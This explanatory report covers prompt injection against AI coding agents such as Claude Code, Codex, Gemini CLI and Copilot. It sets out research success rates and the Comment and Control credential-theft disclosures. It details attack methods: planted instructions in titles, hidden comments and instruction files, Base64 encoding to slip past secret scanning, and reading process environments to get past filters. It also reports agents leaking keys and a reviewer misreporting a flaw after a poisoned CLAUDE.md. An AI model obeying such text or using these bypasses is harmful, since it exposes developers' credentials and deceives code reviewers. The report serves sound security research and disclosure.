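# Prompt injection and unsafe tool use in AI coding agents, and how vendors reward and disclose the flaws

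## What is a coding agent, and how can text it reads become a command?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and use online services while working on software. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent runs the tests, searches the project for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again, often with nobody watching each step. The agent also reads a lot of text that the developer did not write. Some of that text may come from an attacker, and the model may follow it as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

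### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in a sequence of text, cut into small units called tokens, and produces more text that plausibly continues it. It keeps no memory between calls. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does the rest. It supplies the model's context, runs the tools the model requests and enforces permissions. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the harness lists the available tools in plain text, with instructions for requesting one. When the model's reply contains a request in the right form (a tool call), the harness runs the function and adds the result to the text for the next call to the model.

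Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a full turn in OpenAI's Codex. In his example, a developer asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to the project's README, the introductory text file that most software projects include. Before the model receives this request, the harness puts it at the end of a long prompt, after general instructions, the tool definitions, a description of the sandbox (a restricted environment meant to limit which files, processes and networks the agent can reach), any standing guidance from the user, and the name of the current folder.

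The model now either writes a final answer or proposes a tool call. In Bolin's example, the tool call is a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the tool call and the file's contents to the end of the unchanged prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times within a turn and ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

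The model chooses which tools to call, but the operator's rules determine whether those calls run, as Anthropic explains to developers who build on its agent. If the rules forbid a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries something else or reports that it cannot continue.

The check takes several forms. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, Claude Code in manual mode starts with read-only permissions and shows an approval prompt, where the user can permit or refuse the action, before it edits files or runs commands that could change the system. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions instead. One reason for the switch, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), was that users were approving 97% of the prompts, many of them probably by reflex. Sandboxes also have gaps. The one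 Bolin describes covers only Codex's built-in command tool, so tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, have to supply their own restrictions.

These checks matter a great deal because the agent has the developer's access. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the agent can access: the project's files, its version history and any command the user could run from the terminal.

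### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection does not

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on websites that has been around for nearly thirty years. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a site asks for a visitor's name and pastes the answer into a query, a hostile visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command.

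In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. David C points out that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it receives the user's request, the vendor's rules and a stranger's README as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

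Prompts do have some structure. In Codex every item in the prompt carries a role, and the roles rank in order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Vendors also train models to put the user's instructions above text in a document that looks like an instruction, which helps. But a role only signals how much weight the model should give a passage, and because that weighting is learned, unforeseen wording may defeat it. A parameterised query does not depend on learned behaviour to keep data separate from commands. David C regards training, detecting suspicious text and marking untrusted passages as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the instruction.

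David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a classic confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair such a program. If they can't fully repair the model, they have to limit what it can do when confused. The argument shows that nobody can guarantee the model will resist attacks, but not how often attacks work. Anthropic reports that in a test of auto mode it commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models. Within weeks, however, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relayed a researcher's claim to have beaten auto mode.

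### Who plants the text, and what has to fail

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) sort attacks by how the text reaches the agent. In direct injection, the attacker writes into the agent's main input channel. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text somewhere the agent will later read it, such as a code comment, documentation page or bug report. The indirect form matters more for coding agents because the person at the keyboard usually owns the machine and gains little by attacking it. It also requires no access to private systems, since the least capable attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's scheme can only post content in public places.

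Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into breaking its vendor's rules. Developers who make this mistake tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor. They have some reason to do so with an ordinary chatbot. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, observe that a chatbot's damage stays in text the user can read and reject. A coding agent can install packages, change files and send data over the network before anyone has read anything.

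Planted text can normally cause that kind of damage only if the model obeys it and proposes the harmful action, and the harness then permits the action. The harness can also fail by itself. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code in which a poisoned project configuration file caused code to run before the developer had typed a prompt or even seen the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Flaws in a harness resemble ordinary software bugs in that they tend to behave the same way each time and a new version can remove them. Whether a model obeys planted text is a matter of probability, so it is much harder to tell when a vendor has fixed the problem.

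### The lethal trifecta, in one README

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an agent can leak its user's secrets. The danger arises only when a single agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

Suppose the developer who wanted a diagram in the README also has a private notes file in the project folder, and its first line is the team's favourite colour. The agent can post comments on the project's public discussion page. Some weeks ago, an outside contributor slipped a paragraph into the README asking any AI assistant working on the project to look up the colour in the notes and mention it in a public comment.

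At the start of the turn, the context contains neither hostile text nor the private data, though the agent can reach that data. The model makes a reasonable call to read the README, and the harness allows it. The result brings *untrusted content* into the context. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it next makes a call to open the notes. The file is inside the project folder, so the harness has little reason to block the call, and *private data* enters the context. The model then makes a call to post the comment. This is the *way out*, and the last point at which the harness can intervene. A careful user reading the approval prompt might wonder what the colour has to do with the diagram, but a user who has approved fifty prompts that afternoon might not. If the notes held an access token instead of a colour, the same three steps would steal a credential.

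The contributor could instead have put the paragraph in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. The harness loads these files as trusted project guidance, so the planted text would be in the context from the start, without the model having to request the file.

Willison notes that vendors have fixed most published attacks of this sort promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out, which limits the product less than removing its access to private data or outside content would. That only prevents data theft, and an attacker who wants the agent to delete files or add a vulnerability to the code doesn't need to send data out. For those attacks, it is better to follow David C's rule of thumb and assume that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

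### Agents with nobody at the keyboard

Many agents now work inside a build pipeline (also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery), which automatically runs jobs when someone proposes a change or files an issue. On GitHub, the code-hosting site, the usual system is GitHub Actions. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

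A workflow is a file in the project's repository that lists one or more jobs and the events, or triggers, that start them. A trigger might be a new issue (a bug report or request that a user posts), a proposed change or a time of day. The jobs run on servers called runners, and each runner that GitHub supplies is a new virtual machine. A job usually needs credentials. GitHub gives it a token that lets it act on the repository, for example to read code or post a comment, and the maintainers can store other secrets for it, such as a key for paid calls to a model.

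Strangers cannot write to someone else's repository. To contribute, they make their own copy, called a fork, change it, and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the change. The ordinary trigger for pull requests takes the workflow file from the pull request itself, so a stranger may have written the commands that the runner carries out. GitHub therefore gives workflows triggered from forks a read-only token and no other secrets.

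Some jobs cannot work under those limits, so GitHub offers a second trigger, `pull_request_target`. It takes the workflow from the project's main branch, which outsiders cannot edit, so GitHub gives it access to the secrets and a token that can write. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* warns that maintainers often undo this protection by having the job fetch and run a stranger's code, a mistake that has led to several serious compromises. GitHub scheduled the trigger to be blocked by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026, except in projects that set their own policy.

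GitHub advises anyone who must fetch a stranger's code this way to inspect it only as data and never execute it. That rule is much less clear for an agent than for a conventional program, because inspecting text exposes the agent to any instructions in it. The agent can follow those instructions even if the job runs none of the stranger's code. Maintainers also have a reason to pick the riskier trigger, since an agent without access to secrets has no key for its own model. Isbarov and colleagues changed the trigger in Google's workflow for this reason when they tested it on pull requests from forks. The job then has all three parts of the trifecta: the token, the stranger's text, and public comments that can leak data. In 2026, an attack called Comment and Control reached agents of this kind using only pull request titles, issue text and hidden comments.

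### What happens to a report

A researcher who finds a flaw like this normally tells the vendor before making it public. Anthropic asks people who find one in Claude Code to keep it private and report it through HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for vendors. It also asks them to include steps to reproduce the flaw and to allow time for a fix.

The next step is triage, in which someone on the vendor's side tries to reproduce the behaviour and decides whether it counts as a vulnerability. The decision depends on the threat model, the vendor's statement of which attackers and situations the product should withstand. If the report falls outside the threat model, the vendor may close it as Informative, meaning the vendor acknowledges the report but does not accept it as a vulnerability, and usually does not pay.

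If the vendor accepts the report, it rates the flaw's severity, commonly with CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much harm follows. Many vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reports of security flaws within a stated scope. More severe flaws generally earn more, though a valid report can still earn nothing. Willison describes a researcher who got Claude's chat product to leak a user's name, city and employer in 2026. Anthropic fixed the flaw but declined to pay, saying its own staff had already found it.

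The vendor then repairs the product by changing the harness, the model or a service on its own servers. Two public records may follow. One is a CVE, an identifier for a single vulnerability (the Claude Code configuration flaw is CVE-2025-65099), which security scanners use to find affected software. The other is an advisory, the vendor's notice naming the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The order of these steps varies, and a vendor can pay for a report and repair the flaw without publishing either record. A company whose developers still run an old version of the agent would then have no notice to act on and no identifier for its scanner to match.

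## How often do coding agents obey planted instructions?

Published success rates for prompt injection against coding agents range from about 0.4% to 84%. Some of the spread comes from differences between models, and much of the rest arises because researchers put the planted text in different places and count success in different ways.

### Poisoned rule files in Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the highest figure in *Your AI, My Shell*. They built a test framework called AIShellJack and planted instructions in rule files, which tell an editor's agent how a project's code should be written. Developers often copy these files from public collections. Liu and colleagues took five from a collection with more than 33,000 stars on GitHub and paired each with a real open-source project.

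Their 314 payloads (pieces of planted text) cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods used by real attackers. The commands came from a library that security teams use to test their defences. Liu and colleagues described each command in neutral language, removing words such as "adversary" and "steal", and presented it as a debugging task to complete before any other work. Most payloads did not give the exact command, so the agent had to work it out.

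The framework then opened the project, asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules, and allowed it at most three minutes. The editors were Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102. Most tests used Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model automatically, but Liu and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both editors. They switched off approval prompts throughout.

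Coding agents run commands all the time, so a command being run does not mean that an attack worked. Liu and colleagues therefore used two measures. The execution rate is the share of tests in which the agent ran any command, and the attack success rate is the share in which it ran something matching the payload's purpose. To check for a match, their software split the expected command into pieces and looked for the same pieces, or equivalents, in what the agent ran. It recorded a success if at least a fifth of the pieces matched, or if any match went beyond routine set-up such as creating a folder.

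That rule is lenient, so two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The software identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, and 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the whole intended action.

In Cursor's Auto mode, attack success ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The difference between running any command and running the attacker's command was clearest on a TypeScript project. Cursor in Auto mode and Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro each ran commands in about 88% of tests there, but Cursor ran the attacker's command in 83.4% of tests and Copilot in 41.1%. In most of its other tests, Copilot ran only ordinary development commands.

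The same model obeyed planted instructions at different rates in different editors. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed 69.1% of payloads in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed roughly 75% in Cursor (Liu and colleagues give both 73.9% and 76.8%) and 41.1% in Copilot. An attack success rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness and may not carry over to the same model in another product.

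The 84% is not a reliable estimate of a developer's everyday risk, because nobody could refuse a command in these tests and some of the payloads asked for fairly mild things, such as listing the machine's settings. Success averaged 91.1% for payloads that gathered information about the system and 55.6% for those that sent data out. Success also depended heavily on how the planted instructions were worded. In a smaller test of 20 payloads, removing the heading that made the task compulsory cut the number of successes from 15 to 0 or 1, depending on what remained. Changing the developer's request had little effect.

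A determined attacker might do better, since the payloads used plain language with no attempt at disguise. Approval prompts may also protect less than they seem to. When Liu and colleagues told the agent to write the commands into a source file instead of running them, 277 of 314 attempts produced a file with malicious content, which would take effect when the developer next ran the program. But the tests date from 2025, and the editors and models have changed a lot since then.

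### The same request in a pull request and in an instruction file

Isbarov and colleagues tested newer models in live build pipelines. For each run, their GitInject framework creates a real GitHub repository, installs a workflow for the agent, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. When the agent finishes, the framework checks what happened on GitHub, such as whether a token appeared in a public comment, and then deletes the repository.

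Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. The attacks were designed to leak credentials, get a flawed change past the agent's review, list the owner's private repositories, or run up the owner's bill for model use. Of 23 pairings of an attack with a workflow, 15 succeeded against at least one model. They ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same outcome.

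The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, excluding the billing attack and Cline's agent. OpenAI's models faced fewer attacks in the first column because OpenAI's workflow does not handle issues.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Text in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
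| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

One attack was a planted instruction for Google's agent to find and publish the key it uses to pay for model calls. The attack failed in all five runs on all three Gemini models when the instruction was in the pull request's description, but it worked every time when the instruction was in GEMINI.md.

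The difference comes from how the harness presents each text to the model. A pull request's description arrives as part of the task, and newer models increasingly refuse commands found there. The harness loads GEMINI.md earlier, as trusted project memory, and the Claude and Codex agents treat their own instruction files in much the same way. Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

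The job works on a copy of the project with the stranger's change already merged in. If that change adds or edits an instruction file, the harness loads the stranger's version as if the owner had written it. The stranger can therefore instruct the agent that is reviewing the change, before any maintainer has accepted it.

Attacking the agent's judgement is perhaps the more worrying use of this channel, because it needs no secret and no command. Isbarov and colleagues proposed a security module with a subtle flaw that let an attacker learn about secret tokens from how long it took to compare them. They also added a CLAUDE.md file telling the reviewer to leave such comparisons to another team. Claude followed the file, reported that the comparisons were handled properly, and raised only minor issues. Without the file, it found the flaw.

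Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the table, although older models from the same companies had obeyed the instruction files. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed both instruction-file attacks. Isbarov and colleagues decline to infer a trend from two attacks per model, and they cannot tell whether capability, training or the vendor's own prompt made the difference. The billing attack did work on Opus 4.7, using a very long description to draw out a very long reply. That cost the owner $1.11 per pull request, compared with $0.32 when the model refused.

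Projects rely on instruction files to give agents their real conventions, so vendors can't simply tell agents to distrust those files. Instead, either the model has to spot a malicious instruction inside a file it has been told to obey, or the harness has to keep outsiders' versions of the file from reaching the model. The second approach needs a complete list of such files, and vendors keep adding new kinds.

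Attackers can also hide the text from human reviewers. In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security published the Rules File Backdoor, an attack on Cursor's rule files and Copilot's instruction files. Isbarov and colleagues describe it as using invisible characters to conceal instructions from anyone checking the file. The attack relied on a project adopting the poisoned file, and a developer was present when the agent read it. In GitInject, the file arrives with the pull request and no developer is present. Comment and Control instead used the less trusted pull request and issue channel.

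### Other platforms, other wordings and the limits of five runs

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They wrote both workflows themselves, so the results do not apply to either company's own AI products. The attacks through CLAUDE.md worked in five out of five runs on all three platforms.

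Attacks through the pull request description were less consistent. Neither attack worked on GitHub or GitLab. On Hugging Face, the credential attack worked five times out of five, and the attack on the agent's judgement worked once. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face workflow gave the description the same standing as the instruction file, but they did not examine the agent closely enough to confirm this.

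To test whether these results depended on the attacks' exact wording, Isbarov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of the two attacks ten times per channel, changing the phrasing, order and surrounding text. They ran each version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 instruction-file versions worked and all 20 pull request versions failed. This doesn't necessarily contradict AIShellJack, where removing one heading ruined the attack, because Liu and colleagues removed the parts that made the request persuasive, and a paraphrase can keep those parts.

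Five runs still give little information about rare events. On the 95% intervals that Isbarov and colleagues use, an attack that fails all five times could have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that succeeds all five times could have a rate as low as 56.6%. By the same formula, it would take about 380 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 1%. The zeros for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are encouraging, but they do not establish that the true rates are near zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

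### Why simulated tests missed attacks that worked

Live tests are slow, so researchers often use simulators, which intercept the agent's tool calls and return made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live outcomes for 69 combinations of attack, model and user request. The attack worked on GitHub in 14 of the 69 combinations. AgentDojo predicted four of these successes, a miss rate of 71%, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none.

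Attacks often failed in the simulator for reasons other than the model's behaviour. On a real runner, the step that fetches the project can leave GitHub's access token in a settings file, and an obedient model reads the file and leaks the token. In a simulator, the model may make the same tool call, but the file doesn't exist, so the call returns nothing and the simulator records a failed attack.

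AgentDojo also predicted success for 8 of the 55 attacks that failed live. Some attacks are meant to make the agent read a credential that the real sandbox has removed, or send data over a connection that it blocks. GitHub's own rules can also stop an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack in which text hidden in an error log would lead an agent to attach a release label to unreviewed code. It worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks first.

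The 71% should not be taken as AgentDojo's general miss rate, because six of the ten tasks behind the comparison involved things that exist only on a live runner. Isbarov and colleagues also acknowledge that the three simulators weren't designed for build pipelines. The comparison still shows why overall accuracy can mislead. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail. Because most did, they matched the live result 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo.

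### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Both GitInject and AIShellJack used attacks that a small team had prepared in advance. The security company Gray Swan ran a competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes that gives a better idea of what many people can find by trying. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

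There were 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. In a typical coding scenario, the user asked the agent to fix a bug, and the participant tried to use the planted text to make it add a backdoor. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Software checked the action, and a language model usually judged the reply.

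Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Coding scenarios were the hardest to attack, with an average success rate of 2.51%, compared with 4.82% for agents using other tools and 3.13% for agents operating a computer through its screen. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training.

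These rates are far lower than AIShellJack's, partly because of how they were counted. The denominator includes every experiment by participants of any skill, even attempts they never submitted for judging. About 13% of submitted attacks succeeded. The concealment rule lowers the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on the final reply. The 16% figure is more relevant to a build pipeline, where the reply might go unread until the damage is done.

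Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. That bound is reasonable for an average attacker, but a few participants were much better than the rest. One wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, and they worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them more vulnerable. In a later comparison, one open model, Kimi K2, obeyed 35% of attacks without reasoning and 30% with it.

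Participants kept finding successful attacks on every model at a fairly steady rate and showed no sign of running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed 2.5% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro 16%. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test that reuses attacks found on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

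### What vendors publish about their own models

Some vendors now report prompt injection scores in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 shows that adaptive attacks, which change in response to what has failed, succeeded 0.41% of the time on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

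OpenAI's figures show that prompt injection succeeds far more often when it is indirect. In August 2026, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks, through emails, web pages and code repositories, succeeded 3.77% of the time, or about 75 times as often. The direct-attack rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a coding agent that reads a stranger's files.

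SecurityWeek reported that in a 2025 test of an email assistant, one kind of adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three companies, because each company tested different tasks with a different automated attacker, and a weak attacker makes a model look safer. The scores are most useful for comparing models from one vendor on the same test. The models have also changed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Anthropic's Fable 5 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dates from September.

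Vendors also differ in whether they report how often repeated attacks succeed. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures in early 2026 and found that only one had published success rates for 1 to 200 attempts.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A small chance of success per attempt can add up quickly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

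Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the competition. At that rate, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.951, so the attacker has a 4.9% chance of at least one success. The chance rises to 39% with 100 attempts and passes 50% at 139. At the 2.51% average for coding scenarios, it passes 50% at 28 attempts.

The same calculation shows why it matters what a vendor's percentage measures. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts worked, it already accounts for repeated attempts and indicates a much stronger defense.

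The evidence suggests, however, that attempts are often not independent. In GitInject, five runs of the same attack on GitHub always ended the same way, so an attacker who resent a failed text would probably gain little. In the competition, participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. If those 13 were equally vulnerable and the other 24 completely safe, the average would still be 0.5% per attempt, but an attacker who picked one scenario at random and tried 100 times would succeed in about 27% of cases, compared with 39% if all 37 were equally vulnerable.

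Attackers can raise their success rate by studying each failure, changing the text and keeping whatever works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. The 0.5% average therefore understates the risk from an attacker who has already found a working attack.

The formula also leaves out the defender's response. A maintainer who sees 20 suspicious pull requests from one account can block that account. An attacker can get around this by sending one pull request to each of 100 unrelated projects. If those projects are like random draws from the competition's scenarios, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises back to 39%, even if most of the projects are safe.

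## What happened when three vendors paid for the same flaw in their GitHub agents?

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub would all leak credentials from a build pipeline in much the same way. An attacker put instructions in a pull request or an issue, the agent followed them, and the credentials appeared in a comment or a file on GitHub. All three vendors had already paid for reports of the problem, but none had published an advisory or a CVE.

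Guan named the attack Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that attackers use to send orders to hijacked machines and collect stolen data. In this attack, GitHub carried both the orders and the stolen data, so the attacker needed no such server. Guan tested Anthropic's agent first, then the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan published the details on 15 April, and a copy is available as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026).

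### A pull request title in Anthropic's security reviewer

Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* introduced automated reviews to catch flaws such as SQL injection before they reach production. In the GitHub version, a script builds a prompt from the pull request, starts Claude Code, and posts Claude's findings as comments.

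The script copied the pull request's title into the prompt unchanged. Guan wrote a title that seemed to end the description of the pull request and begin a new set of instructions.

The script had also started Claude Code without restricting its tools and had passed it all of the script's environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Pipelines commonly use them to supply secrets. Claude ran a command that listed the runner's active processes and their environment variables, then returned the output as if it were a security finding. The script posted this finding, including the project's Anthropic API key and GitHub token, on the pull request.

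The output also went into the job's log. Guan considers the log a stealthier place to collect the credentials, because maintainers rarely read it and an attacker can avoid leaving a trace in the pull request's discussion.

A thief can use the API key to run up charges on the project's account. The damage from the GitHub token depends on its permissions. The example set-up in the README for Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer* action lets the token write to pull requests but only read the code. Other projects may grant it more access. The same command would also reveal any other secret in the runner's environment.

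### An issue in Google's Gemini agent

Google's Gemini CLI Action helps maintainers with tasks such as sorting issues, and its prompt includes each issue's title, body and comments. The researchers opened an issue with instructions in the title, then escalated them in comments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, they added a fake section of "trusted content" after the genuine text, which overrode Gemini's safety instructions. Gemini then posted its own API key as a public comment on the issue.

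The team's academic paper, *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack on the same action in more detail. The workflow in the paper had two defences. The prompt labelled the stranger's text as untrusted, and the harness allowed only a short list of commands, such as ones that print or search files.

They disguised their planted text as a bug report about failed authentication, in which they asked for routine diagnostic information and never outright for a secret. The permitted commands were enough to get the key, because Linux presents details of running processes as files. The command's own process no longer held the key, but its parent process did, so the agent read the key from there and posted it as a comment.

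Fendley and colleagues also built JAW, a program that automatically looks for attacks like this. JAW first works out which events start the agent. It then runs a copy of the workflow to see how a stranger's text ends up in the prompt, and tests which tools the harness really permits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an attack and revises it after each failure.

Against Google's action running Gemini 2.5 Pro, JAW needed an average of 1.3 rounds to make the model attempt the harmful step and 6.0 rounds to complete the theft. Two general-purpose jailbreak generators never completed the theft within ten rounds on any of the three Gemini models tested. These averages come from only three trials per model, but they suggest that the restrictions in code were a harder barrier than the model and that the attacker had to understand the runner to get past them.

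Google's response looks weak because it strengthened the layer that JAW usually got past in one or two rounds. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports, citing Guan, that Google added "guardrail prompts" to the agent's system prompt and left its tools unchanged.

### A hidden comment and three failed defences in GitHub Copilot

A maintainer can assign an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, which then works on the code and opens a pull request. Guan's issue contained a short, visible request for help with debugging, and harmful instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display. The maintainer saw only the request, but Copilot received the source text, including the comment.

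After the maintainer assigned the issue, Copilot listed the runner's processes and their environment variables, encoded the list, saved it in a file with a harmless name and put the file in a pull request. The attacker could download the 158 KB file and decode it. The file contained four credentials: two GitHub tokens, a token for Copilot's service and a one-time value tied to the job.

Like the other two agents, Copilot relied on its model's training and on warnings in its prompt. GitHub had also added three defences to the software around the model, and Guan got past all of them.

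*Environment filtering* removes sensitive variables before Copilot runs a command. Each process has its own copy of its variables, and GitHub's filter changed only the new command's copy. Copilot's main process and a separate process that connected the agent to outside services through MCP both kept their credentials. The runner allowed the command to read the variables of both processes. Microsoft later found a related gap in a different Anthropic agent, Claude Code Action. Anthropic had filtered the variables available to commands, but the agent's file-reading tool could still access the API key.

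Before Copilot's changes go to GitHub, *secret scanning* checks them for recognisable patterns, such as the fixed letters at the start of every GitHub token. This should catch a token that someone pastes into a file by accident. Guan's instructions had Copilot convert the list to Base64, a common way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The conversion changed the opening letters, so the scanner found no match. Anyone can reverse Base64 without a password.

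The *network firewall* allows connections only to approved addresses, which must include GitHub's because Copilot delivers its work there. The stolen credentials went out in a pull request, the same route Copilot uses for its normal output, so a firewall that checks only the destination cannot distinguish the two.

The first of the three gaps probably mattered most, because the agent cannot leak a credential that its tools cannot read. The other two are harder to close, since an attacker can always choose another encoding and Copilot has to send work to GitHub to do its job.

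### Which projects could a stranger attack?

Guan stresses that many of these workflows start automatically. In the usual indirect attack, someone plants text on a web page and waits for a victim to ask an AI to read it, but on GitHub, opening a pull request or posting a comment may be enough to start the agent. The three products differed a lot in how easily a stranger could use this.

The attack on Anthropic's reviewer was the most restricted. Anthropic's example set-up uses the ordinary trigger, under which GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests from forks. A stranger could not have stolen an API key by opening a pull request from a fork of a project that had copied the example. The attacker needed a project that used `pull_request_target`, or enough access to open a pull request from inside the repository.

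That still leaves many projects. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, a brief on VentureBeat's coverage, states that most agent integrations need `pull_request_target` to get their secrets. Anthropic's own example shows that not every set-up needs it.

The rule about forks does not cover issues, so it did not stop the attack on Gemini. Anyone who could start the workflow with an issue or comment could try to steal the key, unless the project checked the author first.

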